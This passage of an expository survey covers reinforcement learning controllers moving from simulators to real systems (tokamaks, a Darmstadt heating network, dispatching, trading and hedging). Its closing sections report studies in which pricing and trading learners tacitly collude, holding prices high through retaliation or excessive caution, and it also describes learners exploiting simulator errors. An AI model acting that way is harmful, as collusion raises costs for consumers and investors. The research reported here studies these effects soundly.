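| 60% | −20 | −24.5 | Heating | −20 |

The two errors are the same size, but only overestimating the value of waiting does harm, because the learner then chooses to wait and the workshop is worse off. If the simulator underestimates that value, the learner avoids waiting and the error has no effect. So even when the simulator's errors average to zero, the learner's choices turn out worse on average than the simulator predicted.

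The same thing happens when an engineer picks the best of several finished policies. Suppose ten policies would all perform equally well on the real plant. The simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 percent of the true value. The scores are right on average, but the engineer installs the policy with the highest one. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the expected overstatement is

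$$5\% \times 1.54 \approx 7.7\%$$

The winner looks about 7.7 percent better than it is, and it is no better than the nine that the engineer rejected. This is a form of selection bias. With 100 policies the overstatement grows to 12.5 percent, and with 1,000 to 16.2 percent. (Traders who pick the best of many strategies by testing them on past prices have the same problem.)

Choosing the policy with the highest score still helps if the policies differ in true quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 percent, the chosen policy appears about 10.9 percent better than the average policy but is actually about 5.4 percent better.

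If chance events in the simulation had caused the errors, the engineer could get a fair estimate by running the winner again. But more runs won't reveal errors in the simulator's physics, because each run repeats them. To find those, the engineer needs a different simulator or the real plant.

A learner also searches far more thoroughly than an engineer comparing ten candidates. It may adjust its policy millions of times, each time toward a higher score, so it can move toward policies whose simulated scores are too high. The 7.7 percent figure doesn't apply directly here, because the simulator's errors are usually similar for similar policies.

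### From simulated to real plasma

Degrave and colleagues achieved the best-known successful transfer, on the TCV tokamak. A tokamak's coils shape the plasma and keep it away from the walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold heat but makes it unstable, so any small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the coils correct it.

Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. The learned policy, a single neural network, replaced all of these. It read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma before the network took over. The team did not tune the network on the device, so it ran with the weights it had at the end of training.

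The simulator calculated how currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another. It described the plasma's internal profile with a few adjustable numbers rather than calculating how heat and current spread inside the plasma. Even this simplified model was slow, and a later version took about five hours on a single processor core to simulate one second. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies at once, and training usually took one to three days.

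They knew of several ways in which the simulator was wrong, and took a specific measure against each.

Real sensor measurements arrive late and contain noise, and power supplies don't deliver exactly the voltage that the controller requests. The team estimated the delays, noise and voltage offsets from TCV data and added them to the simulator. The team also varied the voltage offset at random between training runs. An unstable plasma can move a long way during a short delay, so a policy trained without delays could respond too late on the device.

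**Unknown plasma conditions.** Nobody could say in advance what the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile would be in a given experiment. The team therefore used domain randomization, which means training over many simulator settings so that the policy tolerates not knowing the true one. If $\xi$ stands for the settings and $P$ for the range from which the software draws them, the learner looks for

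$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

where $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the policy's expected discounted reward in a simulator with those settings. The team took the ranges from past experiments, drew new values at the start of each run, and did not give the values to the policy.

In the tank example, suppose half of the training runs use a 40 percent chance of cooling and half use 60 percent. Waiting then averages −21.5 and heating −20, so the learner picks heating, which is right for the true value of 50 percent. But if the true chance were 40 percent, heating would be the wrong choice, because it would still average −20 while waiting would average −18.5.

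Randomization also reduces selection bias, but only for errors that differ between settings. If the engineer scored each of the ten policies in 25 simulators with independent errors and averaged the results, the 5 percent error would shrink to 1 percent, and the overstatement in the winning policy's score would shrink to about 1.5 percent. An error shared by all 25 simulators would not shrink. On TCV, for example, no pressure setting could fully compensate for the missing model of how heat spreads.

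MPO trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the future reward of each action. Because the policy received neither the plasma settings nor the full state, one set of measurements was not enough to determine what would happen next. The critic had a memory, so it could infer some of the missing information from earlier measurements. It could also be large and slow, since the team needed it only during training. A critic without memory did worse, even with nearly five times as many parameters.

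The policy had no memory, which helped it run fast enough. Degrave and colleagues warn that a policy with memory might specialize to the simulator's particular behaviour.

**Penalties for unreliable regions.** The team knew that the simulator represented some plasma conditions badly. If a policy entered one of them, the software stopped the run and gave the policy a large negative reward. A policy that has learned to avoid these conditions cannot exploit the simulator's errors there.

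The same approach dealt with a hardware fault. The power supply could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction and the controller requested too low a voltage. The team penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current reversed. It learned to stay within coil current limits in the same way, but staying within them in the simulator does not guarantee staying within them on the device.

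### How accurate the controller was

For the main test, the team considered it reasonable to aim for a plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) and a shape within 2 cm of their targets. The actual errors were both much smaller. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors on TCV for this test and for four more difficult plasmas.

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, with changes of current, shape and position | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
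| Strongly elongated | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a much larger tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake, which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

In the main test, the current error was about 0.5 percent of the target, and the shape error was about 3 percent of the vessel's half-width. The shape errors are given to two decimal places but are less certain than that, because no instrument measures the plasma's boundary directly. The team reconstructed the boundary afterwards from magnetic measurements, and such reconstructions typically match the visible boundary to within about 1 cm.

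The results show that a policy can move from a simulator to an unstable physical system without further training, but not that it controls the plasma better than a conventional controller, because the table compares the policy's performance only with its targets. Some small errors also persisted. Training did not guarantee that the policy would avoid disruptions, in which the plasma escapes control, so Degrave and colleagues advise using a simpler fallback controller or other protection on machines that cannot tolerate disruptions.

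### When better simulation results stop helping

A year later, much of the same team returned to these problems in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). They tried to make the controller more accurate by giving the maximum reward only for a perfect match to the target shape. The old reward reached its maximum at any shape error below half a centimetre, so the learner gained nothing by reducing the error further.

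They tested three controllers on a simple task, holding the plasma's shape steady for one second.

| Controller | Shape error in the simulator | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| From the earlier work | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Improved training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Improved software and stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The improved software helped both in the simulator and on the real machine. The stricter reward then halved the error in the simulator but raised it by about a quarter on the real machine. This would happen if the learner had begun to fit details true only of the simulator.

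The evidence is limited, however, because the table reports only one TCV experiment for each controller. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter controller may have tolerated this less well. They still conclude that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit on this task until the gap between simulation and experiment is narrowed.

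Their snowflake experiment had a more mixed result. This shape depends on the position of two points where the shaping magnetic field cancels out. The stricter reward cut the error in tracking those points from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in the simulator, but only from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV. Then, 0.58 seconds after the handover, the plasma's vertical oscillations grew until it disrupted. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before that, so it does not reflect the disruption, which was the most serious failure of the run.

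Tracey and colleagues also tried to reduce persistent errors. Conventional controllers often do this with an integral term, which adds up past errors and strengthens the correction the longer an error lasts. The team gave the network the average error in electrical current so far as an extra input, which considerably reduced the persistent error in current in the simulator. They chose this over a network with its own memory because they thought such a network was more likely to fit the simulator too closely.

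*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used an integral term to compensate for differences between simulator and machine. The policy controlled only the plasma's vertical position and, in seven representative experiments, typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target. The standard controller was about as accurate but required more effort from the coils.

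Persistent errors can also come from the measurements. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controls how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. On the real machine, the rotation followed its targets but with a persistent error. The simulated test and the real experiment used different programs to produce the rotation profiles. This difference strongly affected the policy's actions, and a perfect model of the plasma would not have removed it.

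### Outside the training range

Domain randomization protects a policy only within the range of conditions that the designers chose. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) saw this on the DIII-D tokamak. Their simulator modelled how heat spreads through the plasma, but it left out external heating when they trained their earlier controllers. They started each run at a random temperature to represent hot and cold plasmas, but the plasma then cooled, so the controllers practised mostly at low pressure.

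Real experiments at DIII-D often use powerful heating, which raises the plasma's pressure. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of the controllers at a range of pressures. The plasma's shape and position stayed within 2 cm of their targets at low pressure, but at high pressure the errors reached 3 cm in shape and 8 cm in the position of the plasma's centre. One controller trained at a normalized pressure of 0.37 still kept control at 2.4, though less accurately. Its larger errors disappeared when the operators switched the heating off.

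For the next controllers, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant during each run. This let the controllers practise at a steady high pressure. On the real machine, their errors did not visibly grow with pressure, and the shape stayed within about 1.5 cm of its target overall.

The new treatment of pressure probably explains much of this improvement, because the errors had followed pressure closely. But the later controllers also trained on more past experiments and for a different plasma shape, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. One large error remained in the height of the point where the magnetic field cancels out, which was typically off by about 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues trace this error to the current near the plasma's edge, another quantity that they had not controlled in training.

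Limited training data can also limit a simulator's range. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained on records of 832 past experiments to simulate HL-3, a Chinese tokamak. The network is much faster than a physical simulator, and a policy can train in it within 22 minutes.

Such a network predicts one millisecond ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so small errors can accumulate. If each step added an error of 0.1 percent in the same direction, the prediction would be off by 40 percent after 400 steps. During training, the team gradually replaced the recorded inputs with the network's own predictions, so that it learned to predict from inputs containing its own errors.

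When the network was trained only on plasmas with currents of 300 to 600 kA, its prediction for a 700 kA plasma was wrong by 152.6 kA. Adding two to four experiments at 700 kA to its training data reduced the average error by about 90 percent. A policy trained in the simulator then controlled the real plasma for 400 milliseconds without retuning. The current in that test was about 300 kA, the lower end of the range in the records.

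*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) reports that groups had demonstrated learned magnetic control on five tokamaks (TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U) by October 2026. The transfer on TCV was therefore not just luck, though each group had to deal with the faults of its own simulator.

### The Darmstadt heating network

Lademann and colleagues analyse a transfer from a simulator to the real heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. It went worse than the transfers in fusion, although a factory's heating network looks much easier to control than a plasma, because it changes slowly and a mistake rarely does damage within seconds.

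The network has a gas boiler, two units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank, which the controller cannot control directly, sits between the heat sources and the users. The controller has to keep the water hot enough while minimizing the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance. Storage should help, because the units can run when electricity is expensive and their heat can be stored for later.

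The project trained a PPO policy that made a decision every three minutes. Its simulator included the physical equipment and the local control software that operates the pumps and valves. Both the learned policy and the factory's existing rules ran for 90 simulated days and then for three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulator: rules | Simulator: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
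| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (degrees) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average running time of the gas units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In the simulator, the learned controller cut costs by 18 percent and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. On the real network, it cost about 4 percent more than the existing rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It kept only a small advantage in emissions. The controller was stable throughout, so the engineers had no dramatic failure to investigate.

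The test lasted only three days, and although the team controlled the heat demand, it could not give both controllers the same starting temperatures. These limitations could easily account for a difference of 0.3 cents per kWh. They are less likely to explain the temperature shortfall, which grew from 0.9 to 3.5 degrees for the learned controller but stayed at 1.1 for the rule-based one.

The team had calibrated the simulator against real data. Lademann, Clement and colleagues had reported in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that an earlier version underestimated electricity use by 13.3 percent and gas use by 11.6 percent over 24 hours. After further calibration, the errors over two days were 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas.

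These figures had two weaknesses as evidence that the simulator was ready. They describe total energy, in which errors at different hours can cancel out, while the controller's biggest failure was in temperature. Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, so the best fit may lie outside that range, and the parameters may be compensating for something missing from the model. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

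The test of the earlier version was also limited because the factory's usual rules were in control at the time. It could show how well the simulator reproduced the network under those rules, but the learned policy behaved very differently. The policy kept the storage tank in constant use, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran one of the two gas units. A simulator that is accurate under the usual rules can be wrong when a new policy runs the equipment so differently.

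Lademann and colleagues offer three explanations for this odd behaviour. The policy received no forecasts of demand or prices, so it could not plan for expensive hours. The reward weights and the delay before savings appeared may have given it too little incentive to reduce long-term costs. The discount factor may also have made later savings count for too little.

These three factors explain why the policy did not take advantage of changing electricity prices, but not the gap, because they also applied in the simulator, where the policy still beat the rules. The paper points to the simulator's model of the network as the cause of the gap, without identifying which part was wrong. The experiment data are public, as *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* describes, so other groups can look for the fault.

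### Orders that nobody carries out

Even a simulator with a perfect physical model would differ from the real system if the plant did not carry out the controller's orders. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) studies this problem in dispatching, the task of choosing an idle machine's next job.

A dispatching policy usually trains in a simulator where its information is current and the machine starts whatever job it picks. In a factory, the information comes from several systems and may be out of date. The chosen job may be waiting for a quality check, its material may be missing, or a worker may do something else first. The records often show only that the dispatch order failed, so a team that later learns from them may blame the policy for a missing part.

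Hoss and Klarmann propose a layer of software between the policy and the factory. It offers the policy only jobs that appear both physically possible and formally released:

$$J_{\text{candidates}} = J_{\text{physical}} \cap J_{\text{released}}$$

If new information invalidates the policy's choice before the order takes effect, the software cancels the order and runs the policy again. It also keeps separate records of what the policy chose, how the factory's computer systems responded, what physically happened and whether a person intervened. Engineers can then distinguish a bad decision from a good one that was based on outdated information.

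The test simulated a single machine. The software had 0.85 time units between observing the factory and committing to an order, and the delay before information arrived varied.

| Delay of information | Share of delays shorter than 0.85 | Average lateness without the layer | Average lateness with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 0.3) | All | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| Medium (0.1 to 1.5) | About half | 11.2 | 6.4 |
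| High (0.5 to 3.0) | About one in seven | 13.7 | 13.1 |

The lateness figures give more weight to important jobs. With medium delays, the layer also reduced invalid orders per run from 61.8 to 48.7, and the machine completed as many jobs as before. With long delays, the layer hardly helped, because most news arrived after the order had taken effect. The separate records would still show why an order had failed.

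The study demonstrates the idea but does not test a learned controller. It used two simple rules, including one that always does the job with the earliest deadline, and did not involve a real factory. Because the rules learned nothing from a simulator, they could not have failed by exploiting its errors. Their failures came entirely from outdated information and blocked orders, so a more accurate model of the machine would not have prevented them.

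### What the teams knew about their simulators

The transfers differ most clearly in how precisely each team could name what was wrong with its simulator.

| Case | Known fault or limit | Response | Result on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV (Degrave and colleagues) | Delays, uncertain plasma conditions, unreliable regions | A specific measure for each | Errors well within the team's aims |
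| TCV, stricter reward (Tracey and colleagues) | Resistance uncertain | Random variation in training | Shape error rose as the simulated error fell |
| DIII-D, earlier controllers (Subbotin and colleagues) | No external heating | Random starting temperatures | Errors grew with pressure |
| DIII-D, later controllers (Subbotin and colleagues) | Poor results at high pressure | Training at many steady pressures | No visible growth with pressure |
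| HL-3 (Wu and colleagues) | Errors accumulate over many steps | Training on the network's own predictions | Controlled the plasma for 400 ms |
| Darmstadt (Lademann and colleagues) | Energy totals off by 5 to 6 percent, parameters at their limits | Calibration | Higher cost, larger temperature shortfall |

At Darmstadt, the parameters at their limits were a sign that something was wrong, but they didn't show what. Lademann and colleagues varied the demand data and starting temperatures during training, but they describe no variation of the physical parameters. Varying those might have produced a more cautious policy, but it would not have helped much if the model lacked a whole process, such as the way hot and cold water form layers in a tank. Lademann and colleagues plan to learn from records of the real network instead, which would reduce their dependence on the simulator but introduce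 the problems of offline learning.

The fusion and heating results differ partly because they were measured against different baselines. Degrave and colleagues compared their policy with target values, while the Darmstadt project compared its policy with the controller it would replace. The fusion results are more modest when compared with existing controllers. Xing and colleagues only matched their standard controller's accuracy, and Tracey and colleagues write that learned controllers still have significant drawbacks compared with traditional ones.

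The tasks also differ in ways that probably favour fusion. A controller holding a plasma at a target gets new measurements 10,000 times a second, so it can correct many of the errors that a wrong model causes, but a controller minimizing cost has no target to return to. If the simulator underestimates the cost of running the storage tank in an unusual way, the policy cannot detect the error from the next measurement.

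Fusion teams can also find out sooner whether simulator results hold on the real machine. A TCV experiment lasts one to two seconds, and a single one was enough to raise doubts about the stricter reward. At Darmstadt, each controller needed three days, so repeating the comparison five times would take a month.

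## Markets that respond to the controller

Unlike the engineers in Darmstadt with their boiler, the designers of a trading program cannot assume that the same action will have much the same effect next month. The program's orders move prices, and other traders, some of them also learning programs, change their behaviour in response. A Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities, but in a market these probabilities depend on what other traders are doing and change as those traders learn.

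### What a backtest leaves out

Traders usually test a strategy with a backtest, which replays recorded prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. Those prices formed without the strategy's orders. In a real market, a trader's own orders can move the price, an effect called market impact. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers and shows other traders that someone wants the shares, so the price rises while the trader is still buying.

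Suppose a signal predicts that a share will rise by 10 basis points, or 0.1 percent. Buying 1 percent of the day's volume raises the average price the trader pays by 2 basis points, and larger orders raise it in proportion. A trader who buys $q$ percent of the volume earns

$$\text{profit} = q\,(10 - 2q)$$

while the backtest reports $10q$. If $100 million of the share trades in a day, one unit of profit is $100.

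| Share of daily volume | Profit in the backtest | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | −100 |

The best trade size is 2.5 percent. A learner trained on the backtest would never find it, because every additional share adds to the reward in the backtest. The learner would always trade the largest amount its designers allowed. If they had set a limit of 10 percent to protect against rare errors, it would trade 10 percent and lose $10,000 every day.

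Testing on a later year's prices, the usual precaution against picking a strategy that was just lucky, would not reveal the problem, because those prices also formed without the trader's orders. But the backtest is nearly right for small orders, overstating the profit by only 2 percent at 0.1 percent of volume.

Other traders may also discover the signal and act on it first. If this reduces the signal's value from 10 to 6 basis points, a program that still buys 2.5 percent of the volume earns 2.5 instead of 12.5. It would earn 4.5 if it cut its orders to 1.5 percent, but it could not learn to do so from the old records.

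### Practising against copies

Games also have opponents who respond. Learning programs handle them well through self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. The opponents are part of the training environment and improve along with the program. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can produce a policy that is hard to beat, even for opponents it did not train against.

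Self-play carries over less well to markets, because traders can also gain together at the expense of others. A strategy's success then depends on what the other programs have learned to do. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using pairs of pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high together. The pairs earned 85 percent of the extra profit available from full cooperation. When the team gave each program a new partner, the figure fell to about 20 percent. It then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

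Trading firms face a further difficulty because their competitors' programs are secret. A firm therefore cannot copy them to train against, as DeepMind could with its own Go player.

### Order execution

The best-documented commercial use of reinforcement learning in finance is order execution. For example, once a pension fund has decided to buy a million shares, the program decides how to split the order over the day. Buying fast pushes the price up, but buying slowly risks the price rising for other reasons before the order is complete.

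The Canadian bank RBC launched an execution system called Aiden in 2020. Slides by Matt Taylor of the University of Alberta set it out as a reinforcement learning problem. The state describes the share and the market, and the actions are to do nothing, trade a little or trade a lot. The reward compares the price obtained with the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP:

$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum \text{price} \times \text{volume}}{\sum \text{volume}}$$

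The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is a sensible benchmark for small orders, but a large order affects the benchmark itself. If a buyer accounts for 40 percent of the volume, its own trades carry 40 percent of the weight in the average, so the comparison shows only 60 percent of the gap between its price and everyone else's. A buyer responsible for all the trading would match the VWAP exactly, however far it had pushed up the price. The price when the order arrived does not have this flaw, and RBC later added a version of Aiden for that benchmark, as RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* describes.

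The evidence that Aiden trades well comes from RBC. Finextra's *RBC launches AI-guided electronic trading platform* reports the bank as saying that the system coped with changing markets without constant recoding and makes more than 32 million calculations per order. The number of calculations does not show that clients got better prices. According to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, the bank plans to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products.

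Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported that JPMorgan would expand LOXM, an execution system trained on billions of historic and simulated trades, after a European test that the bank's executives said was successful. In 2019 JPMorgan launched a second system, DNA, for currency trading. A JPMorgan executive told Markets Media that DNA's sole goal was to minimize market impact. A system with only that goal would do best by not trading at all, so it also needs a requirement to complete the order.

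JPMorgan later phased DNA out. Risk.net's article *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* attributes this to complexity and problems interpreting the data, and says the bank turned to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients. This is also the bank's own account, but a firm has less reason to exaggerate a withdrawal than a success.

Euromoney's *The world's best bank for FX data and analytics* describes a tool that now lets JPMorgan's clients replay their past orders under different settings. The tool adjusts the results for market impact using the bank's own cost model, which corrects the main error of a backtest if the model is right. In the example with the 10-point signal, estimating the impact at 1 basis point instead of 2 would lead to buying 5 percent of the volume, which earns nothing.

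A 2026 CFA Institute article compared a learned execution policy with a rule that spreads an order evenly over time. The learned policy did better in roughly two thirds of cases. Both faced identical price paths, so the comparison was fair but left out how other traders would have reacted to each. The share of wins also doesn't show whether the losses in the remaining third were larger than the gains.

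### Hedging

A bank that sells an option, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, loses money if the share rises far enough. It can protect itself by holding some of the shares. Standard theory gives the exact number to hold if the bank can adjust its holding continuously and at no cost, but in practice each adjustment costs money.

In *Deep Hedging* (2018), Buehler, Gonon and colleagues replaced the formula with neural networks that choose the holdings. The training objective measures the risk in the final profit or loss and can include transaction costs, market impact and risk limits. The method does not depend on a particular model of how prices move, so it is a general optimizer, but the bank still has to supply the costs, the limits and the measure of risk.

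In their illustration, the networks did better than the standard solution once trading had a cost. The prices came from the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random. The result shows that the method can find good hedges when the price model is correct, but not that the model describes next year's market. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that many published examples of learned trading depend on synthetic environments, and that others leave out practical steps such as preventing leakage, where information from the future enters the training data.

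*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) trains and tests directly on S&P 500 option data instead of assuming a price model. Because this method replays past data, it cannot show how the market would respond to the hedger. This matters little for a small hedger, but the error would grow if many banks trained similar programs and all bought shares at once.

### Simulated markets

To include the market's response, researchers build simulators in which programs, called agents, trade with each other. *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019) introduced one that can run tens of thousands of agents, each sending orders to a simulated exchange. Its message system is modeled on Nasdaq's, and every message takes time to arrive. When a new program places a large order, the other agents trade against it and the price changes, so the price impact comes from simulated trading rather than a specified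 formula.

ABIDES can also replay a historical day. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) uses this to compare the two kinds of test on the same data. In the interactive version, agents trade on noisy information from the historical record, so the simulated price can differ from the recorded one.

A market simulator reproduces the exchange more accurately than it reproduces the traders, because its designers can copy message formats and network delays from published rules but have to invent the traders' behavior. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) gives an example with 100 "zero-intelligence" agents, a standard type that follows simple, partly random rules and does not learn. Researchers can check whether the simulated prices have familiar statistical features, such as clusters of volatile periods. But quite different populations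 of traders can produce the same features and would respond differently to a new order.

The gap between simulation and reality is harder to close in markets than in fusion, where the teams had equations for the magnetic fields. A market simulator has to model the strategies of competing firms, and those strategies may change once the new program starts trading.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

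If several learners share a market, each is part of the others' environment. Calvano and colleagues studied this in a simulated market where two firms sold similar products. Each product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.9.

A separate program set each firm's price, choosing from 15 options. It knew only both firms' prices in the previous period and its own profit. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. With 225 possible pairs of past prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

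$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the new observation. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually switched to those with the highest estimated value. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

The team measured the result on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and 1 is the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

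$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, each run 1,000 times, the average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting the team examined most closely, the average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

The high prices might have meant only that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To test this, the team forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. This response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the team removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not respond to a cut, they priced almost competitively. Both results indicate that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

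### Two routes to collusion in trading

Financial markets should make this harder, because traders see the price move but not who moved it. In the example with the 10-point signal, if two traders both know the signal and their combined orders move the price, trader $i$ earns $q_i(10 - 2(q_1+q_2))$.

| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | 1.67% | 5.56 | 5.56 |
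| 1.25% | 1.25% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1.875% | 1.25% | 7.03 | 4.69 |

The first row shows ordinary competition, where neither buyer can gain by changing only its own order. In the second row, both buy less and do better, but either one could then gain by buying more, as A does in the third row.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, placed two Q-learning programs in a market where a market maker set the price from the total flow of orders. In every period, each program chose how much of a new asset to trade, knowing the asset's true value and the previous period's value and price. Other participants traded at random or responded only to the price. The team ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and continued each until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

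With little random trading, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75, but profits were only about 10 percent above the competitive level. The increase is small because even full cooperation would not raise profits much. In the table, it raises them by 12.5 percent, and three quarters of that is about 9 percent.

In this quiet market, the programs traded cautiously as long as the price stayed close to what cautious trading would produce. When the team pushed the price further away, both programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which cost them money, and then became cautious again. The price served as a signal that someone had stopped trading cautiously. When the team removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

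With a lot of random trading, neither program could tell from the price what the other had done, yet the extra profits returned for a different reason. Suppose a cautious order always earns 4, while an aggressive one either earns 25 or loses 15 with equal probability, for an average of 5. A learner that tries the aggressive order once and loses 15 will record a low value and avoid it, so the estimate stays low. A learner that gains 25 will keep using it and see the estimate fall toward 5. Errors that make aggressive trading look bad therefore last longer than errors that make it look good. Dou and colleagues call the result "artificial stupidity". Each program would do better by trading more aggressively, but both earn more when both are too cautious.

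When one program was forced to trade aggressively for a period, the other retaliated in the quiet market but did nothing in the noisy one.

Either way, trading became more expensive for others and prices reflected the assets' true values less accurately. In the quiet market each program earned about 54 per period, mostly from investors who ignored new information. Since profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, collusion accounts for roughly 5 of the 54.

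Collusion may also arise without retaliation or excessive caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza found that even simple learners that did not monitor one another could fall into cycles of cooperation, because their experiments became statistically linked. They also showed that a market's rules can be designed to withstand this.

### Speed, realism and the word "collusion"

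The experiments took a very long time to settle. The next table converts the number of periods into continuous trading time.

| Experiment | Periods | If a period lasts 5 minutes | If a period lasts 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, typical setting | 850,000 | 8 years | 14 minutes |
| Dou and colleagues, fastest | 20 million | 190 years | 5.6 hours |
| Dou and colleagues, slowest | 50 billion | 475,000 years | 19 months |

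No shop would wait eight years for its pricing software to learn. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, that firms can train their software in advance, and that trading periods are much shorter in financial markets. The point about trading periods is weaker than the table suggests, because the trading experiment reveals the asset's true value at the end of every period, whereas real traders rarely learn within a millisecond whether they were right. Training in advance is also of limited use if each program has to learn to cooperate with a particular partner.

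Faster algorithms are a better answer. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses a neural-network method that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months if each period lasts five minutes. But the learned responses made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes other work in which replacing the table with a neural network sped up collusion, and a forced price cut again led to retaliation.

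Critics also doubt that the results would hold in a less predictable market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results were not robust to noise and that better learners, which explore more, might collude less. Noise did weaken collusion in the pricing experiments. Random changes in demand reduced $\Delta$ from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, and a competitor that entered and left the market at random reduced it to below 0.60. In the trading experiment, however, collusion from excessive caution grew stronger as noise increased.

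The point about better learners is harder to answer. Dou and colleagues argue that excessive caution is a general feature of reinforcement learning, but they tested programs that used simple tables and left neural networks to future work. Most of these experiments also matched programs of the same type, which may coordinate more easily than the varied software in a real market.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the programs have none. Calvano and colleagues would partly agree, because they reserve the word for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments, so excessive caution would not count. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effects, as profits above the competitive level together with an opportunity for each trader to gain briefly at the others'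 expense. The choice of word makes no difference to the investors who lose money, but it matters in law because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and these programs would leave no evidence of either.

None of these studies shows that trading programs have colluded in a real market. Goldstein (2026), one of the three researchers behind the trading experiment, says in slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum that the data for such a study are not readily available. The experiments are good evidence that independent learners can reach collusive outcomes, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

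### What one trader's limits cannot cover

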